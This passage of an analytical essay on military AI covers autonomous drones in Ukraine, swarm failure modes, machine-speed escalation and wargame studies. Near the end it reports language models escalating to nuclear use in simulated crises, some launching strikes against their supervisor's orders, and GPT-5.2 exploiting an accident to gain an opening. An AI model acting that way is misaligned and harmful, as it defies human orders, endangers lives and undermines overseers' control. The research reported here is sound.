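Senator Ruben Gallego thought 90 days was too short. In a letter to the Pentagon, Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons and targeting software from killing American troops, and warned that an enemy might trick hastily fielded systems into doing so. The Tornado case suggests he was right to worry about friendly fire.

Congress has meanwhile begun to write its own rules. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would define what human judgment requires, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Operators would need a way to supervise a weapon and stop it, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind each target it selected. The Pentagon would also have to keep a register of failures and near misses. The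 House committee's version would extend Directive 3000.09 to software that plans missions and selects targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. That would cover systems like Maven. The Senate's record-keeping rule may be the most useful of these, because it would let investigators of a strike like the one on Minab see what the system had contributed.

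The Pentagon's deadline passed on 3 September. Searches in early December found no revised directive, although the department may have issued one without publicizing it. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials set out a schedule on 30 November for the new command, which will use the weapons. The Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is to begin operating by 1 October.

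## Fighting without pause and why it makes battles harder to predict

One of the Times reporters' concerns is that AI systems do not tire and that combat becomes less predictable. Something besides endurance must make a battle hard to predict, because a minefield also works without rest and its behavior is simple, while exhausted soldiers can act unpredictably.

### Fewer people for each drone

An ordinary small drone needs a pilot's attention from launch to impact, and pilots need sleep. To keep one drone over a road day and night, a unit needs three pilots on eight-hour shifts, and to keep five there it needs fifteen. If software does the flying and one person can supervise all five, three people are enough.

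Ukraine is short of soldiers and is building its drones to need fewer operators. *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that the Ukrainian unit Lasar's Group has a single operator run a raid by five bomber drones. *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) describes a similar system for cargo drones. The operator marks an area on a map, and software works out routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS, and the operator takes manual control only in the final minutes. The ministry credits the technology with helping one battalion double its deliveries within a month.

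The staggered takeoff probably matters as much as the software. If a trip takes an hour and a human must pilot the last five minutes, one person could in principle guide twelve drones that arrive five minutes apart, but only one of them if they all arrived together.

Much of the growth in robot warfare has not depended on autonomy. Ukraine's ground drones completed over 30,000 missions in October 2026, including supply runs and evacuations, up from 7,511 in January (Farrell, 2026, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*). Yet Steckler (2026) writes in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, that the vast majority of uncrewed systems in the war are far from autonomous. A person steering a drone from a shelter can hand over to a colleague at the end of a shift, which a driver under fire cannot easily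 do.

### What still runs out

A drone's battery runs out long before its pilot tires. If a drone can fly for 30 minutes and then needs an hour on the ground, a unit needs three drones and 48 launches a day to keep one in the air. Larger drones fly longer, but many need a catapult. An American company's representative told Steckler that catapults in Ukraine are scarce and reliably break after about twenty launches. A crew that launched once an hour would wear one out in less than a day.

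The battery also has to power the onboard computer, so small drones carry weaker software. Steckler reports that the best object-detection models on such devices perform roughly 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions. Rain, dust and smoke hide the ground from the camera. Every uncrewed system in Ukraine still needs at least one pilot, and often a whole crew, so the country trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025.

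Most attack drones fly only once, so their use is limited by supply. Ukraine allocated around 30 billion euros to buy 9 million drones in 2026, or nearly 25,000 a day, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. A force with that supply can attack without pause even if people steer every drone, but even perfect software can't keep attacks going once the drones run out.

Communications can fail for everyone at once. In November, new speed restrictions on Starshield, a satellite service that Ukrainian crews use to hunt Russian drones, applied across all Ukrainian-held territory. Kryzhanivska writes that after three days, every mission that relied on the service had reportedly failed.

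The most important military effect of machines that need no rest may be that they tire the people defending against them. In early December Russia sent some 60 to 65 jet-powered drones at Kyiv in daylight over 48 hours, although such drones work better at night. Raids at all hours leave air defense crews less time to sleep.

### Drones that finish the attack themselves

Autonomy has spread fastest in the last part of a drone's flight. In terminal guidance, an operator picks a target on the screen, the software locks on to it, and the drone keeps flying toward it even if jamming cuts the radio link. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that short-range Ukrainian drones got terminal guidance on a large scale in 2025. Fixed-wing drones with a reach of about 150 miles behind the front got it next, and in spring 2026 they began relentlessly attacking Russian supply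 convoys.

Some drones also navigate to the target area on their own. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) describes how a camera scans roads, rivers and the shape of the land, and software compares them with stored satellite images to locate the drone.

Steckler cites a CSIS estimate from March 2025 that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent, though the strikes remain imprecise. To get seven or eight drones to their targets, a unit would then have to launch ten instead of about fifty, which would do more to help it keep fighting than any reduction in its pilots' need for sleep.

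It is less clear how many drones have such guidance. Dozens of Ukrainian units use one autonomous model, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). DroneXL reported that in late 2025 the company Auterion was shipping more than 33,000 guidance kits to Ukraine, where factories could make up to 200,000 small attack drones a month. At that rate, the kits would have equipped about five days' output.

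The guidance usually doesn't replace the person who chooses the target, either. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer in Ukraine's National Guard calls it "task-level autonomy", meaning that software tracks, helps navigate and steers the final approach. In March 2026, the KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* still described military AI as mainly human-in-the-loop. Three months later, according to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026), Ukraine's defense minister announced that an interceptor had automated 95 percent of an engagement with a Shahed, the one-way attack drone that Russia uses in large numbers. The figure is the software's share of the work, not its success rate, and the remaining 5 percent may include the decision to attack.

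Russia may have gone further. Kryzhanivska reported on 5 December that drones with autonomous guidance had struck Kyiv on 2 December, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. These designs run on single-board computers that cost about $100. It is unclear whether the drones over Kyiv chose their own targets or only steered themselves to places people had picked.

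### One operator and 200 drones

According to a widely repeated report from January 2026, one Chinese soldier supervised 200 autonomous vehicles in a test. Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026), in *PLA Watch*, trace the report to a 20 January broadcast by the state broadcaster CCTV about a test by the Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology. The "vehicles" were fixed-wing drones launched from several trucks or other vehicles, according to DroneXL (2026). CCTV said that a single soldier *could* control more than 200 of them, while algorithms divided up the tasks and switched drones between scouting, diversion and attack.

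The test evidently happened, but state television is the only source for how well it went. The claim that one soldier controlled 200 drones leaves out everyone who fueled, loaded and launched them. "Control" must also be meant loosely, because giving each drone ten seconds of attention would take one person 33 minutes. *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2026) describes a Chinese state company that advertises a 96-drone swarm under one person's control. The company also says its drones can finish the mission with no signal, which would leave that person little control after launch.

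A group of drones is a swarm only if the drones coordinate with one another. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that ten thousand drones each looking for a target would not be a swarm. If they cooperated, they could attack from several directions at once, or repair their own radio network when some of them were lost.

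Journalists often miss this distinction, and Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) criticizes them for calling any large Shahed raid a swarm. *NATO Drones* (Fink and Westlake, 2026) maintains that Ukraine already uses real swarms. But Steckler considers the technology immature and vulnerable to jamming, and in January the head of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that sells drone autonomy, called the state of swarming "overstated." His view deserves some weight because he had a commercial reason to say the opposite.

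### Conditions missing from the training data

Running many machines for long periods affects how predictable a battle is because rare failures appear sooner. A fault that occurs on average once in 1,000 flying hours would take about four months to appear in one drone flying eight hours a day, but five hours among 200 drones flying at once.

One cause is unfamiliar surroundings. Engineers train a detector on pictures that people have labeled, adjusting it until its labels match theirs. The detector then relies on whatever features distinguished the objects in those pictures, which may include the summer grass around the tanks. When snow covers the grass, the detector still produces a label and a confidence score, and the score may be high even if the label is wrong.

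Navigation can fail in the same way. Suppose a drone finds its position by comparing a village with a satellite image from the spring, but artillery has since flattened the village and a new track runs through the fields. The software may find no match, or match the wrong road and send the drone several miles off course. Steckler notes that visual navigation struggles in poor visibility and where the surroundings change quickly, conditions found in most battles. A Ukrainian soldier whose unit tested AI targeting told Euromaidan Press that it worked poorly on vehicles moving over uneven ground, though a slow processor might also explain that.

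More data would help, but armies have little of it. The driverless-taxi company Waymo has data from over 500,000 hours of driving in the places where its cars operate, and it still uses remote staff for difficult situations. Nobody has similar data for a war that has not started. Fixing one fault can also create another. Steckler describes autonomous cars that were trained on crash data and then swerved so hard that they crashed more.

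Soldiers misjudge things too, but they do so in different ways and at different times. Drones with the same software tend to fail together. If *n* drones each succeed with probability *p*, and *r* is the correlation between any two of them, the number of successes typically varies around its average by

√( *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) ).

If 100 drones each have an 80 percent chance of hitting their target and their failures are independent, a commander can expect about 80 hits, with a standard deviation of 4. A correlation of only 0.1 between the failures raises the standard deviation to 13. If the drones all hit or all miss together, it is 40. The average is 80 in every case, so a commander who saw only the average in a test report would not know how widely the results could vary. The Starshield failures are a real example of correlated failure, although the shared weakness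 there was a satellite link.

### An enemy who adapts

An enemy will try to create conditions that the software handles badly. Steckler recounts that US Marines once fooled an AI surveillance camera by hiding inside cardboard boxes or posing as trees. Troops on both sides in Ukraine set out inflatable and plywood decoy weapons, and wear cloaks that hide their body heat from thermal cameras.

Decoys can make a detector's measured accuracy out of date overnight, even if its software hasn't changed. In the earlier illustration, a detector searching for 100 missile launchers produced 90 correct flags and 198 false alarms, so 31 percent of its flags were right. If the enemy then adds 300 plywood launchers, realistic enough that the detector flags 90 percent of them, the detector produces 270 more false alarms and the share of correct flags falls to 16 percent.

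The other side then responds, and success rates change again. Axe describes a Slovak volunteer who flew drones in Ukraine until early 2025 and came home disillusioned because jamming so often defeated them. Within months, terminal guidance had largely solved that problem. Russia meanwhile attached fiber-optic cables to many of its drones, which made them immune to jamming. A commander who planned an attack using last year's success rates could be badly wrong, without knowing whether those rates were too high or too low.

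Adaptation is getting faster because each attack also produces data. According to Kryzhanivska, the Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin argues that Russia flew its December raids on Kyiv by day partly to calibrate the drones' optical guidance, and that it used civilians' videos to see what the drones had hit. This is one analyst's reading, but it would explain why Russia accepted the disadvantages of attacking in daylight.

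### Simple rules with unplanned results

Drones can also surprise their owners when every one of them works as designed. For example, ten drones might attack ten trucks under one rule: each drone attacks the most valuable truck that no other drone has claimed, and announces its claim by radio. When the radio works, one drone attacks each truck.

Then jamming splits the swarm into two groups of five that cannot communicate with each other. Each group targets the five most valuable trucks, so those five get two drones each and the other five drive on. If the jamming gets worse and no drone can communicate with any other, all ten dive on the same truck. A sensible rule and a broken radio link together produce this behavior, which nobody programmed and which engineers would not have seen if they had tested the swarm only with working radios.

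The front in Ukraine already has a cruder version of this problem. Hundreds of drones and jammers operate close together there, and Steckler reports that friendly fire and frequency interference are widespread. A crew that correctly jams the frequency of an approaching Russian drone may also bring down a Ukrainian one.

Scharre points out that armies have squads, companies and battalions because no commander could give orders to 10,000 soldiers directly. A swarm would not need those layers, but it would also have no sergeants or captains to notice when an order makes no sense and ask about it. If two swarms faced each other, each would also react to the other's unplanned behavior, which is most dangerous in a crisis.

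### RAND's tabletop battle

The research organization RAND made an early attempt to see how autonomous weapons would change a battle. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues adapted a commercial board wargame and had participants play it twice. The game was set in the Baltic states in the 2030s, where an American rifle company with robotic combat vehicles attacked an enemy company in a concealed position, according to Major Cory Wallace and Kevin Mills, two US Army employees, in MilitarySpot's *Bringing Robotic Warfare Into Combat Formations* (2021).

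In the baseline game, soldiers in control vehicles steered the robots remotely. They needed a direct line of sight, each vehicle could control only two robots, and jamming cut the connection. In the other game, the robots moved, found targets and fired by themselves.

Tarraf and colleagues found that, compared with both autonomous and crewed vehicles, the remotely operated robots had disadvantages that an opponent could easily exploit. Keller (2021), in *Armored combat vehicles experts seek to determine if expensive unmanned tanks are*, points out that an enemy could disable the robots by destroying the crewed vehicles that controlled them. The players sent robots ahead as armed scouts and often used them openly as bait.

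Wallace and Mills objected that the rules had settled the result in advance, since the autonomous vehicles "never failed to do what the players wanted." They were arguing for buying remotely operated robots soon, so they had an interest in playing down the result, but their objection is sound. The game also could not show whether autonomy makes combat less predictable, because its rules left out the failures that would make it so. It did correctly identify the weakness of the radio link, which was pushing Ukrainian engineers toward terminal guidance four years later.

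### From the demonstration to the front

A public demonstration in 2026 left out much of what drones could face in battle, since it took place under a clear sky and a person chose the target. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026) retells a Bloomberg reporter's account of watching five Auterion quadcopters attack an old British tank on a Maryland farm. The operator selected five spots on the tank in the lead drone's video and pressed one button. The drones flew the last 200 meters by themselves and hit the tank one after another, carrying chalk in place of explosives.

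Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, lists eight kinds of barrier between such a demonstration and a working force, from immature technology to the time people take to approve an attack. The Pentagon's Replicator program ran into several of them. In 2023 the Pentagon promised that the program would deliver thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025. By then it had delivered hundreds, most of them Switchblades, small attack drones that cost about $100,000 each and had struggled against jamming in Ukraine. Officials told Steckler that the program had to buy through the military branches' existing contracts, and that a committee of the branches chose the aircraft. Units then received the aircraft without guidance on how to use them.

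Commanders also take time to trust AI. During the fighting with Yemen's Houthis in 2024, the captain of an American warship put off installing an AI software update because he was unsure about using it in combat. He may have been right to wait, since a crew under missile attack has little chance to learn how a new program behaves.

Steckler expects a major war to lower most of these barriers. LUCAS, an American copy of the Shahed drone, went from contract to combat in less than a year. Ukraine has cut its approval time for uncrewed systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. But armies that skip testing learn about a weapon's faults in battle. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that if something goes wrong with a weapon, his side stops using it. That is reasonable for a cheap drone with a pilot, but much less so for a swarm that picks its own targets. In May 2025, the Pentagon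 ordered cuts of nearly 74 percent to its testing office's staff and 80 percent to the office's budget.

### When machines make a battle easier to predict

The evidence from Ukraine also supports the view that drones make battles easier to predict. Scharre told Rodriguez that drones seem to be making the front lines more static. Soldiers there report that they cannot gather forces for an assault because defenders spot them with drones and prepare. Surprise has always been one of the main reasons battles turn out unexpectedly, so an army that cannot hide anything large is easier to predict. Satellite images had a similar effect on a larger scale before the 2022 invasion, when they let the United States see Russia's preparations and warn its allies.

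Software is in some ways easier to predict than soldiers. A given version of a program will usually do the same thing in the same situation, and it does not panic or disobey. Engineers can test it in thousands of simulated attacks before anyone uses it, far more than a platoon could rehearse. If the tests include snow, decoys and broken radio links, a commander might know more about how his drones will behave than about how his soldiers will.

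These points are strongest for wars like the current one in Ukraine, where people steer most drones and software handles the final approach to the target. At that level of autonomy, drones have probably made it easier to forecast where the front will be next month, though individual strikes remain unpredictable. The front may not stay this predictable, because that depends on both sides being able to see each other's movements. If an outage blinded one army for three days, the other could have its first chance in years to gather troops unobserved.

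Surveillance also reveals less about software than about tanks. A general can count an enemy's aircraft in satellite pictures and decide not to fight, but Scharre doubts that anyone could compare two swarming algorithms without fighting.

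## How machine-speed decisions could escalate a crisis

If two militaries cannot compare their algorithms in peacetime, they will first learn how those algorithms react to each other in a crisis or a war. The Times reporters worried that fighting could then become too fast for humans to control. Military writers use the term "machine speed" for a pace at which decisions and actions follow one another too quickly for a person to review each step. Fighting at this pace could cause inadvertent escalation, in which a deliberate act unintentionally intensifies a conflict.

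### Two defenses that react to each other

Suppose two countries patrol a disputed strait with armed drones and uncrewed boats, and each lets software protect its own craft. A drone from one country flies close to the other's boat. The boat's software classifies the drone as a threat and jams its radio link. The drone's software treats jamming as the start of an attack, so it switches on a targeting radar and calls in four more drones. The boat now detects a radar and five drones, and opens fire. Each step follows a rule with a sensible purpose, and each government could honestly say that it had only defended itself.

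A person who reviewed the second or third step would probably have stopped there. But if the two systems take turns, with one move every two seconds, and an officer needs five minutes to find out what has happened and decide what to do, the systems will make 150 moves before the officer's decision takes effect.

Few weapons could keep up that pace. Jammers, radars, and guns and interceptor missiles at close range can react within seconds, but a drone that has to fly ten kilometers cannot. Even if each move takes a minute, though, five moves pass before anyone intervenes, and the exchange in the strait reached gunfire in four moves.

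Speed does not by itself make an exchange grow. That depends on how strongly each side responds. If every response is *k* times as forceful as the move before it, then

force after *n* moves = force of the first move × *k*ⁿ.

If *k* is 1.1, the force doubles about every 15 seconds and passes 100 times its starting level in under 100 seconds, unless one side runs out of weapons first. If *k* is 0.9, the force falls to a tenth of its starting level in 44 seconds, which leaves little for the officer to stop.

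Both governments may want *k* below one and still end up with it above one. Each system estimates the other side's force from imperfect sensors, and a designer who worries about being overwhelmed will add a safety margin. If both designers add 10 percent, every response is 10 percent stronger than the last. A person with enough time would notice the growth and reduce the margin.

A false alarm is enough to start the loop. Like faults in drones, rare false alarms turn up much sooner when many systems run at once, such as along a whole border. In a study for the US Air Force, RAND judged that "multiple, interacting forms of automation" pose very significant risks to the stability of deterrence.

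### The flash crash

American financial markets went through a loop of this kind on 6 May 2010, in what traders call the flash crash. According to a joint report that September by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a mutual fund company had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace by the volume of trading, regardless of price.

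High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In one 14-second stretch, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all the trading, but ended up owning only about 200 more than before. The contract lost over 5 percent of its price in four and a half minutes. The fall spread to ordinary shares, and some shares in healthy companies sold for a penny.

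An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then halted trading in the contract for five seconds. The pause was too short for people to think through the crash, but it eased the pressure to sell and gave buyers time to return. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. The exchanges later canceled thousands of trades made at the most extreme prices, and regulators added trading halts for individual stocks whose prices move too far within minutes.

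A financial exchange can halt all trading at once because every order passes through its computers. Two armies have no shared system that could halt them both, and nobody can cancel a missile strike afterward.

A military could limit its own systems, for instance by making them stop after ten shots until a person approves more. In the strait, that would end the exchange after about 40 seconds if the other side's software fired only in reply, but that software might keep firing. Burgess Laird warns in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020) that weapons programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity could attack during a lull that the other side meant as a sign of restraint. A country that paused alone might then lose its boats.

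Some experts still think limits are worth adopting even if only one side does so. Breaking Defense (2024) reported on a wargame run by two American research institutes, the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution. Participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety protocols for drones and uncrewed ships even if China refused to, or agreed and then broke its word. One careful side would still make accidents less likely. In the formula, if one side responds at 1.1 times the previous move and the other at 0.8 times, the combined factor for each pair of moves is 0.88, so the exchange shrinks. One side's restraint can therefore stop escalation if it is strong enough and the other side doesn't exploit it.

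Explaining a loop afterward would also be harder in war. The regulators had a time-stamped record of every order and still took almost five months to explain what happened. Each enemy would have only its own half of the record, and leaders on both sides would want an explanation within minutes. On Rodriguez's podcast, a guest asked how anyone would end a war fought at superhuman speed and admitted that there are no good answers yet.

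### Reasons to strike early

Fear of such a loop could make leaders act before any software malfunctions. Crisis stability is high when neither side would gain by striking first. Laird argues that autonomous weapons would reduce it, because a country that expects a sudden and powerful attack has less time to decide and more reason to strike while its forces are intact. Once fighting had begun, a side that feared losing at machine speed might escalate, possibly to nuclear weapons.

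Laird's most specific example is a war in the Baltic region around 2030. Russia has invaded, and NATO sends swarms of autonomous weapons against the air defenses and command posts in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. NATO only wants to expel the invaders, but Russia's nuclear forces depend on some of the radars and command networks under attack. Moscow might conclude that NATO is preparing to disarm it, and might use its nuclear weapons while it still can.

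This kind of inadvertent escalation requires no software error, and speed plays only a small part in it. Laird acknowledges that Moscow already sees American precision weapons this way. Autonomous weapons would worsen an existing danger by adding to what Russia believes the United States could destroy without nuclear weapons.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* raises the possibility that leaders who understand the risks of AI will think harder about where to rely on algorithms and where to keep people, in both early warning and strikes. The American captain who put off an AI update during the fighting with the Houthis showed this kind of caution, but he had time to decide and was not facing an enemy whose weapons were clearly faster than his own.

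### Games with human players

Nobody has observed a war between two highly automated forces, so researchers have used wargames to study one. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, draws on a wargame about a conventional (non-nuclear) conflict. Human players had AI and autonomous systems and chose how much autonomy to give them. In the game, the speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation.

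The players also changed the autonomy settings to signal resolve and commitment. A player who gave his machines more freedom was presumably telling the other side that he would not easily back down. But a rival cannot see a software setting and may learn of the change only when the weapons start behaving differently. If the signal is more autonomy, the player also gives up time for review when he needs it most. Governments could go much further by deliberately automating nuclear threats.

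Wong and colleagues concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. This is probably because an attack on a crewed ship kills people, which commits their government to respond, while the loss of a drone may not. They also expected machines to be worse than people at understanding the signals that deterrence depends on, especially signals that an adversary wants to de-escalate. People who want to end a crisis usually signal it indirectly to avoid looking weak, and a system that classifies movements and radar emissions is unlikely to recognize such a signal.

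Three years later, CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reached a more reassuring conclusion from two tabletop exercises. The 29 players each had at least ten years of experience in national security. They played Green State, a nuclear power whose ally, Orange State, had a maritime dispute with another nuclear power, Purple State. CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups that differed only in what they were told about Purple's use of AI. One group received an intelligence estimate of how much AI Purple used, while the other knew only that Purple used some.

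In the first round, players responded to a standoff by choosing three measures from a list of 24, ranging from quiet diplomacy to military moves. In the second, Purple hit an airfield and a naval base in Orange State with 20 cruise missiles and killed four of Green's military advisers. In the third, Purple attacked Green's own satellites, early-warning radars and bomber bases with conventional weapons, and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

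The two groups did not differ significantly in their overall strategy, in the parts of Purple's military they wanted to attack, or in how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. Most players combined diplomacy with other kinds of pressure. CSIS took this as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory.

The exercises did not test that view very well. CSIS varied what players knew about Purple's AI, but every group faced a rival with AI. Nothing happened at machine speed either, since the players had time to discuss each round. CSIS had also fixed Purple's moves in advance, so Purple escalated regardless of what Green did, and the games could not produce a loop in which each side reacts to the other.

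The groups were also small, so the study could have missed a real and important effect. If the 29 players were split about evenly between two groups, and half of one group chose some option, around nine in ten of the other group would have had to choose it before the study was likely to detect a difference.

One significant difference emerged after the strikes in the third round. Players who knew the extent of Purple's AI chose limited strikes and talked about preserving a way out, while those who did not know chose a more aggressive conventional response. In the first round, 60 percent of the uninformed players' choices had been mid-level signals to probe what Purple could do, against 36 percent in the other group. This is some of the better evidence that ignorance of a rival's algorithms is itself dangerous, because officials may escalate to find out what they are facing.

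Some players wanted to attack the part of Purple's network that supports decisions, to slow the crisis down and give humans time to respond. Others worried that cutting Purple's communications would leave its AI with outdated information and make its advice worse. An attack meant to slow Purple's AI might therefore make it less accurate without slowing it.

Another reason for calm, according to CSIS, is that wars are rare, so software that learns from past data should seldom predict that one is about to start. That is reasonable for a program that produces forecasts for an analyst. But the designers of a missile defense system will probably set it to raise the alarm on weak evidence, because missing a real attack would be far worse than reacting to a false alarm.

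RAND's and CSIS's results do not contradict each other. RAND's game showed that speed can cause escalation under one set of rules, with one set of players. It cannot show how often this would happen, because one escalation in one game is statistically compatible with a true rate from about 5 to 100 percent. CSIS had a comparison group, which allows stronger conclusions, but only about the one thing it varied. Games like these are good for finding mechanisms that planners had overlooked, such as the use of the autonomy setting as a signal. To measure how likely escalation is, researchers would need many more games in which only the speed of the machines differed.

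### Language models as national leaders

Software can also escalate a crisis by giving bad advice, even when a person has time to consider the decision. An officer with five minutes to review an exchange may ask a large language model what to do, and the Pentagon already had such models in Maven during the Iran war. Researchers have begun to use language models as players in war games because the models can play thousands of games cheaply.

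Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, act as the leaders of invented countries. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five showed some initial escalation. They chose peaceful actions more often than violent ones, but most occasionally turned suddenly to violence or nuclear weapons. Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 newer models and found that some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and that better reasoning did not reduce the risk.

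*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared how language models and over a hundred national security experts played the same game, a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario strongly affected the models' choices. The game had no nuclear options, so it cannot show whether the experts would have been more reluctant than the models to use nuclear weapons.

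The study that drew the most attention, Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (February 2026), had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate the confusion of a crisis, the simulation sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more severe one. Only the side that made the move was told it was an accident.

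Payne reports tactical nuclear use, meaning battlefield strikes with shorter-range weapons, in 95 percent of the games. In 76 percent, at least one side threatened a strategic strike, the kind that destroys a country. Judging by his account, the only game without tactical use was GPT-5.2 against itself, which went on for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear threats. The 95 percent may be somewhat too high, because Payne counts every action above a certain point on his ladder of options, and some of those actions are threats.

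All-out nuclear war occurred three times, once because Gemini chose it. In the other two cases, according to the main text, GPT-5.2 chose a less severe action and the accident rule raised it to the maximum. Several footnotes contradict this and describe all-out war as GPT-5.2's own choice.

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, which ranged from a minimal one to surrender. Payne concludes that the models never accommodated or withdrew, even when losing, and at most reduced the level of violence. The mildest option they used was "Return to Start Line", which made up 6.9 percent of their choices. Its name suggests a return to earlier positions, which many diplomats would consider a form of withdrawal, so it is clearer that the models never made concessions than that they never withdrew.

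GPT-5.2 escalated far more often in scenarios with a deadline. Without one, it crossed the tactical threshold in 17 percent of its games and lost every game against another model. With one, it crossed the threshold every time and won six of eight. Its opponents had come to predict restraint, and some still did on the turn when GPT-5.2 struck. Payne cautions that the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, which may explain part of the change. But if time pressure does have this effect, a model that passed a safety test without a deadline could behave very differently in a fast crisis.

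At least one accident occurred in 86 percent of the games, and these accidents also produced a version of the loop. The opponent saw only a more aggressive move and had to treat it as deliberate, and the side that had made the mistake sometimes exploited it. After one accident, when a human leader might well have called to apologize, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its opponent might now think it was willing to escalate unpredictably, and that this gave it an opening.

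### Fewer nuclear strikes in a larger test

A much larger test in August 2026 produced different results. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Two of the researchers, Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan, had also worked on the CSIS exercises. The team varied which country the model was advising and how the scenario described the danger, and gave each model every version five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

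| | Payne | Jensen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, GLM-4.7, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3 |
| Task | Play a crisis over many turns against another model | Answer one multiple-choice question |
| Nuclear use | 95 percent of games | Under 2 percent of escalation answers for every model |
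| Nuclear threats | In every game | 8 to 22 percent of escalation answers, depending on the model |

Only GPT-5.2 appears in both studies. In Payne's study, Claude Sonnet 4 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in most of its games, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose nuclear use in the study by Jensen and colleagues. The model version and the task both changed, so either could explain the difference.

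The two rates for nuclear use are also closer than they look, because one is a share of games and the other a share of answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made about 31 choices in each. If every choice carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, 47 percent of games would include at least one nuclear use. For 95 percent of games to include one, the chance would have to be about 9 percent per choice. Repetition therefore explains a good part of the gap, and something about Payne's games must explain the rest. Repetition also means that an action whose chance seems negligible in a single answer can become likely over a long crisis.

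Jensen and colleagues found that a model's five answers to the same escalation prompt all matched only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of those prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked such a model twice could receive a nuclear threat as the first recommendation and a diplomatic response as the second. Gemini, the most consistent model on escalation, also chose nuclear use most often.

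The models' answers also varied with the country they were advising. They chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers for North Korea, but in 10 percent for the United States. This might reflect real differences in doctrine, or stereotypes in the models' training texts. Jensen and colleagues did not ask human experts the same questions, so they could not say whether people would have answered differently.

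### Why the models escalate

The rules of Payne's game probably encouraged escalation. The side that chose the more severe action usually gained territory, and enough territory won the game. Mutual destruction ended a game only if both sides launched all-out attacks on the same turn, so a side that launched alone could win. Between real nuclear powers with a second-strike capability, the attacker would expect to be destroyed in return. The game largely lacked this expectation of retaliation, which made mutually assured destruction a reason for caution.

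*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports a small experiment that supports this explanation. League and Dawson, who work at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, had AI players handle a border crisis between two nuclear powers. The players could invent their own moves and set their own aims. They avoided war, and did so again after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

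They ran each version only a few times. Unlike Payne's, their setup had no fixed list of moves and no assigned goals, and they say they do not know which difference mattered. Jensen and colleagues found some sign that the list matters. When they added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 19 percent of escalation answers, often proposing instead a combination of the listed options or one with conditions attached.

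Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame models' trouble de-escalating on their training texts. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private. A model trained on public documents would learn only the exaggerated position.

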